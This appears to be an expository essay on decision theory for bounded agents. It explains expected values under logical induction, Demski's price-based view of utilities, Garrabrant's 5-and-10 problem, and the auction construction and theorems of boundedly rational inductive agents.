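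### Expected values in logical induction

Expected utility theory assumes an agent can calculate averages over outcomes. A bounded agent often can't, because the value of an outcome may depend on a calculation it hasn't finished. Garrabrant and colleagues show how a logical inductor can estimate such a value from its credences.

Let X be an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of even digits in a remote stretch of π. On day n, the agent's expected value for X is

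Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

On day 4, for example, the agent might have credence 0.9 that X is above 0, 0.7 that it is above 0.25, 0.4 that it is above 0.50 and 0.2 that it is above 0.75. The formula adds these up and divides by 4, which gives 0.55. If the agent knew that X was exactly 0.6, its credences would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the formula would give 0.75. The rounding error on day n is at most 1/n, so it shrinks as the days pass.

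The same number is the price of a bundle containing a quarter of a share in each of the four claims. Traders can buy and sell the bundle, so Garrabrant and colleagues can extend their results about credences to expected values. A logical inductor's expected value for any such quantity converges. In the long run, its expected value for a sum approaches the sum of its expected values for the terms, and its expected value for a quantity today approaches what it expects that value to be tomorrow.

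If X measures how well things turn out, this gives the agent an expected utility that it can post long before it finishes the calculation. But someone has to define X first. The theorems guarantee reasonable estimates of a quantity the agent is given, and they don't say which quantity it should care about. (How it could learn which choices pay is a separate problem.)

### Utilities as prices

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) questions what he calls the reductive view of utility, which holds that an agent needs a utility function it could, in principle, calculate from a complete description of the world. Suppose you want someone to press a certain button one day and don't mind when. A program reading through the history will eventually find the press if it happens, but if it never happens, no finite part of the history shows this. The program therefore can't always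 report how good the history was.

A defender of the reductive view may be glad to exclude such preferences, since someone who has them might expect every day to press the button tomorrow and never press it. Demski answers that anyone who considers the preference legitimate has a reason to reject the reductive view instead.

He offers an alternative based on axioms by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent values propositions it can think about, such as "we have a picnic and it rains", instead of whole worlds. If A and B can't both be true, their values must satisfy

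V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Say you have credence 0.3 in a dry picnic, which you value at 0.8, and credence 0.1 in a wet one, which you value at 0.2. A picnic is then worth (0.24 + 0.02)/0.4 = 0.65, which you can work out without describing the rest of the universe.

Demski says his real position rests more on logical induction than on these axioms. On such a view, the agent treats its utilities like prices that it posts and revises. As with credences, it can't expect a utility to go up or down on average. If you value a picnic at 0.65 today but expect to value it at 0.55 tomorrow, a trader who could deal in these values would gain 0.10, just as the bettor did from the agent that expected its credence in rain to fall.

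This view would let an agent care about the button even if it can't calculate whether the button ever gets pressed. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and a machine presses the button if that program ever stops. No program can calculate the exact probability that the button gets pressed, but an agent can keep revising its estimate as it discovers more programs that stop. The view would also let an agent change its mind about what is good by thinking, without having planned the change. Demski's fluid updates would then apply to values as well as beliefs.

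The constraint leaves a lot undetermined, including how to separate values from beliefs. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, different credences can fit the same preferences. Suppose one agent gives A credence 0.5 and value 1, and not-A credence 0.5 and value −1. Another gives A credence 0.75 and value of about 0.67, and not-A credence 0.25 and value −2. Weighted by credence, each agent's values average 0, so both prefer learning A to learning nothing, and learning nothing to learning not-A. If all values are bounded, one can adjust every other credence and value in the same way without changing any preference. An agent that posts its credences as separate prices avoids this ambiguity, but its preferences alone wouldn't have revealed those credences.

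The constraint also doesn't distinguish changes in preference due to insight from changes due to corruption. As with the drug that makes people think they can fly, someone who trusts a pill that would rewrite her values can satisfy the constraint. She violates it if she expects to take the pill and dreads it. The foreseen switch from tea to coffee also violates it, although there may be nothing wrong with either taste.

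Credences can also be checked against outcomes, which utilities can't. The weather settles a bet on rain, and calculation settles a bet on a digit of π. But no observation shows that the picnic was worth 0.65, so a trader who thinks that price is wrong has no payout to wait for. A utility is in this way like a sentence that the deductive process never settles, to which two logical inductors can forever assign different probabilities. Traders can force an agent's values to be consistent with one another and to stop drifting predictably, but they can't force the agent to value picnics at all unless something it will later observe counts as payment.

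## Agents that test promises of reward

A logical inductor can estimate how well things will turn out if an agent takes a given action, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may choose badly. An agent that compares three actions will take only one of them, so two of its three estimates depend on false suppositions, and nothing guarantees that an inductor's credences are reasonable on the supposition of something false. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also warn that their inductor "is not a decision-making algorithm", but by this they mean that it can't decide what to think about, which matters less for action.

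### The option the agent never tries

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses every day between a 5, which is worth 0.5 to it, and a 10, which is worth 1. It takes the 5 if a logical inductor gives a higher expected utility conditional on taking the 5 than conditional on taking the 10. Otherwise it takes the 10. Ideally the agent would learn to take the 10, but with some logical inductors it settles on the 5.

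In Garrabrant's example, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the expected utility at about 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and about 0 if it takes the 10. The second figure is badly wrong, but it is the price of bets conditional on the agent taking the 10, and those bets are refunded when the agent takes the 5. The trader therefore loses nothing and can do the same the next day, and the other traders have too little wealth to move the price.

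So the agent never finds out that its pessimism is mistaken, and no bettor can profit from the mistake. Sam Eisenstat commented that this particular agent could avoid the problem if its inductor were propositionally consistent and certain of whatever has already been proved. The example stands in for harder cases, where the agent can't prove what an option would bring and has to generalize from experience. Benson-Tilsen described a scheme for training an inductor to predict the results of untaken actions, but thought it probably had the same problem.

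An obvious remedy is to try every option occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an option whenever the inductor's credence that it will do so falls below a small threshold. It then learns to take the 10 almost every day. But trying a terrible option even rarely could be disastrous. And if something in the environment predicts the agent's choices, an option may have different results when the agent takes it as an experiment than it otherwise would.

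To show this, Garrabrant changes the utility to (A + 100 × P(A = 5))/1000, where A is the number taken and P is the inductor's credence. When P(A = 5) is near 1, an agent that takes the 5 gets about 0.105. When it is near 0, an agent that takes the 10 gets about 0.010. On any given day, the credence is already fixed when the agent chooses, so the agent finds by experiment that the 10 always yields 0.005 more than the 5. It learns to take the 10 and gets about a tenth of what it could have had.

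### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no estimates for options the agent doesn't take. On each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't specify what reward the other options would have given. The agent tries to get as much reward as possible on the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

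On each round, the agent chooses an option and posts an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. Its challengers are hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory works with any set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

The first is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Its cumulative overestimation after T rounds is

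L_T = (e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T).

For every margin ε above zero, there must be a round after which L_T/T never exceeds ε.

Second, the agent must cover every hypothesis in the set. Suppose hypothesis h promises hₜ on round t. The agent rejects h on that round if hₜ > eₜ. A test set for h is a set of rounds on which the agent took the option that h recommended. The record of h on a test set is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds in that set so far. The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely often, or if h has a test set on which its record, checked only at the rounds when the agent rejects h, goes to minus infinity.

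Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both demands a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Either demand is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no hypothesis can promise more. To meet both in the long run, the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the promises that hold up under testing, and its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate.

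This solves the problem of the 5 and the 10. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises a reward of 1. The agent receives that reward in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate 1, and it can average 1 only by taking the 10 on almost every round.

### A digit of π against a sure 0.4

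Suppose that on each round t the agent can choose either a guaranteed reward of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the digit of π in position 10ᵗ is below 5. Assume that half of these digits are below 5 and that the agent can't predict them better than chance.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Average change in record per test | Can the agent reject it forever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
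| Take the 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | no |
| Take the bet | 0.49 | 0.50 | +0.01 | no |
| Take the bet | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | yes |
| Take the 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | yes |

Because of the first hypothesis, the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.40, but it could still take the sure 0.4 every time. The second hypothesis rules this out. If the agent kept estimating 0.40, it would be rejecting a promise of 0.49, so it would have to test that promise infinitely often, and the record would rise instead of falling. The same goes for promises of 0.499 and 0.4999. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5, and it can earn that much only by taking the bet on almost every round. (A promise of exactly 0.5 would leave the record to luck, so the proof uses promises slightly below it.)

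An agent that ignores promises and follows whichever policy has the highest average reward in tests can end up favoring a worse policy, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Say the agent can choose between 0.2 and 0.4 on odd rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 on even rounds. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5, or the larger number if neither is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first policy only on odd rounds and the second only on even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, although the first is never worse. With promises, the timing of the tests doesn't matter. The first policy can promise 0.4 on odd rounds and 0.9 on even ones, and because it earns exactly what it promised, its record is 0 whenever the agent tests it.

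### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose three hypotheses in the table each start with a wealth of 1: the bet at 0.90, the bet at 0.49 and the sure 0.4 at 0.40.

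| Round | Winner | Winning bid | Digit | Reward | Winner's new wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet at 0.90 | 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Bet at 0.49 | 0.49 | 3 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 3 | Bet at 0.49 | 0.49 | 8 | 0 | 1.02 |

After the first round, the hypothesis that promised 0.90 can bid only 0.10. The auctioneer also gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round, such as 1/(t × i²) for the i-th hypothesis on round t, so that bad luck doesn't shut any of them out for good. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, but the average amount handed out per round goes to zero.

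The agent meets both demands because of the allowances. Any overestimation is deducted from the hypotheses' wealth, which can't go below zero, so if they start with nothing, total overestimation can never exceed total allowances. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate will eventually have enough wealth to win. If the agent still rejects it later, the hypothesis must have lost all its allowances in tests, and the total lost grows without limit.

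The first of these arguments implies that, with the allowances above, the agent's average overestimation after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.012. But the agent is very slow to test new hypotheses. If one hypothesis always bids 0.40, the tenth on the list needs more than 10¹⁷ rounds of allowances to outbid it. Allowances of 1/(√t × i²) also satisfy the conditions and would cut the wait to a few hundred rounds, but they would raise the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10.

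Running the auction takes little more computation than running the hypotheses themselves. If each hypothesis may take on the order of t² steps on round t, the agent can run in on the order of t² log t steps, and log t can be replaced by any factor that grows without limit, however slowly. This is possible because the agent starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds more. It only has to find the largest of a finite list of bids, whereas a logical inductor has to search for prices that suit all its traders at once.

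A BRIA can't run as fast as the hypotheses it tests unless its estimates are almost always 1 or it almost never has a choice. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject that hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it. A logical inductor likewise needs more computation than its traders.

### What a BRIA earns

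If an efficient program can pick an option each round that is guaranteed to yield a reward of at least some calculable amount, then in the long run a BRIA's average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this using a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount.

A similar theorem covers lotteries. If an option's payoffs are random with calculable averages, a BRIA almost surely earns at least those averages in the long run. The same holds for pseudorandom payoffs, like those of the bet on π, provided that even the agent's own calculations can't pick out rounds with a different average. This condition is needed because the agent decides when to test. If it happened to test the bet only when the digit was 5 or more, it could wrongly conclude that the bet was worthless.

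BRIAs can also handle a problem that no logically omniscient agent can. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option on this round, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would take the first option would prefer the second, and vice versa. A BRIA learns to take the first option on almost every round, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

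This would count as a failure in much of the literature on repeated choice, where the standard is regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what the alternatives would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues reply with a problem in which the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25. The agent that minimizes regret in this problem therefore earns the least possible, which is a good reason to judge agents by what they earn.

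That example is a version of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box if and only if she predicted that you would take it alone. BRIAs learn to take the closed box alone, as evidential decision theory recommends. According to *How to do conceptual research*, a case study from 2024, Oesterheld came up with decision auctions by asking how to build an agent that follows that theory. By contrast, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that value-based reinforcement learning, which learns how much reward each action brings, can converge only to policies whose actions are optimal given the policy itself. Taking the closed box alone fails that condition, because taking both boxes would yield more once the predictor expects you to take only the closed one.

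The theorem about guaranteed payoffs applies to Newcomb's problem only if the closed box contains the prize whenever the agent takes that box alone, even just to test a hypothesis. If the predictor can't foresee the tests, a BRIA may find the box empty in every test and give up on it, much as Garrabrant's experimenting agent gave up on the 5.

### Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Oesterheld and colleagues also ask what happens when two BRIAs play the same game against each other in every round. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed strategy. Their folk theorem shows that for every joint pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies of play come as close to that pattern as you like. Conversely, a BRIA that covers some very simple hypotheses never averages less than its maximin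 payoff in the long run.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.9 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two BRIAs can cooperate almost all the time in this game because mutual cooperation gives each of them more than the maximin payoff of 0.2. In the proof's construction, both agents always estimate their reward at a fixed value, such as 0.5. On 90 percent of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. On the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 therefore gets only 0.2 in each test, and its record falls by 0.7.

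The agents cooperate because neither ever tests defection while the other is cooperating. Fear of retaliation, which sustains cooperation in the folk theorems for repeated games, plays no role because each agent cares only about the present round. This shows that the standard permits cooperation, but it is weak evidence that BRIAs would learn to cooperate by themselves, because the two agents in the proof are designed as a pair and test on a shared schedule. The theorem equally allows a pair that defects on 95 percent of rounds and cooperates on the other 5 percent, for an average reward of 0.22 each.

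### From bettors to promises

In this theory, hypotheses replace bettors as the test of an agent. The agent fails if a hypothesis shows that it could have earned more, even if no bettor can make it lose money. Garrabrant's agent fails in this way, because it lost nothing to bettors but accepted only half of what it could get.

The new standard is also weaker because it protects only the agent's average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret their theorem about guaranteed payoffs as immunity to schemes for extracting money, but this immunity doesn't limit total losses. Suppose the agent in the π example can also choose an option that pays nothing, and a hypothesis always recommends that option and promises 1. If the agent estimates its reward at about 0.5, it rejects this hypothesis on every round, so it has to keep testing it forever and loses about 0.5 each time. It can make the tests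 ever rarer, so that the average loss goes to zero, but the total loss still grows without limit. Someone who keeps offering worthless deals with large promises can therefore take unlimited money from a BRIA. A logical inductor would never lose that much to an efficient trader with limited risk. A BRIA needs this weakness to learn, since it can discover what an option pays only by taking it.

The theory also puts few constraints on credences. In each round, a BRIA gives an estimate only for the option it takes. If it could always have a sure 0.9 instead of the bet on π, it would never need to take the bet or have any opinion about the digits. Its estimates for different bets need not fit together as probabilities should. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They conjecture that one could build BRIAs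 from logical inductors that randomize their actions, but they don't think rationality should require randomization.

To test a promise, a BRIA also needs the reward to arrive. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that Oesterheld's examples involve only logical questions that a calculation can settle by a fixed payout date. A logical inductor can have a credence in the consistency of arithmetic, but a BRIA can't learn the value of a bet on it if the bet never pays out.

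### Mistakes that can't be undone

Garrabrant's worry about experiments applies to BRIAs too. If a hypothesis recommends drinking from an unmarked bottle and promises 1, an agent with a lower estimate eventually has to try it. Unlike an agent that tries everything at a fixed rate, a BRIA can ignore a hypothesis that recommends the bottle and accurately promises 0, and it can make its tests arbitrarily rare. Even so, a single test is enough to kill it if the bottle holds poison.

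The damage doesn't count against the agent under the formal standard, which covers only the options the agent actually faces, even when those options depend on its earlier choices. An agent whose first choice leaves it able to earn only 0 from then on may still be a BRIA.

Leaving hypotheses that recommend dangerous actions out of the set requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. People usually learn this from labels, other people's accidents or an understanding of how poison works. A BRIA can use such information when a hypothesis takes it into account, but it can reject a rival hypothesis only on the basis of failed tests. This is the most serious objection to the standard as a guide to action, and it shows what an agent loses by giving up credences about options it hasn't tried.

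The agent is also limited because it considers only the current round, and extending the auction to longer plans is difficult. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss, then to a reward of 0.8 on heads or 0.2 on tails. A fair bid for that reward is 0.5. If a rival can force a hypothesis to sell for 0.51 after the coin lands heads, the hypothesis will get either 0.51 or 0.2, about 0.36 on average, so it will bid too little for a good plan. If nobody can force a sale, a hypothesis that becomes rich early may keep control for a long time.

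The theory's guarantees concern the long run, as those of logical induction do. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and say that no theory could tell us how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. Stuart Russell and his coauthors have a standard that does apply to agents with finite lifetimes. They call an agent boundedly optimal if it runs the best program that its limits allow. But finding that program is generally hard, and the designer, who has limits too, must do it. A BRIA is much easier to build because it may take as long as it needs to find out which promises to trust.
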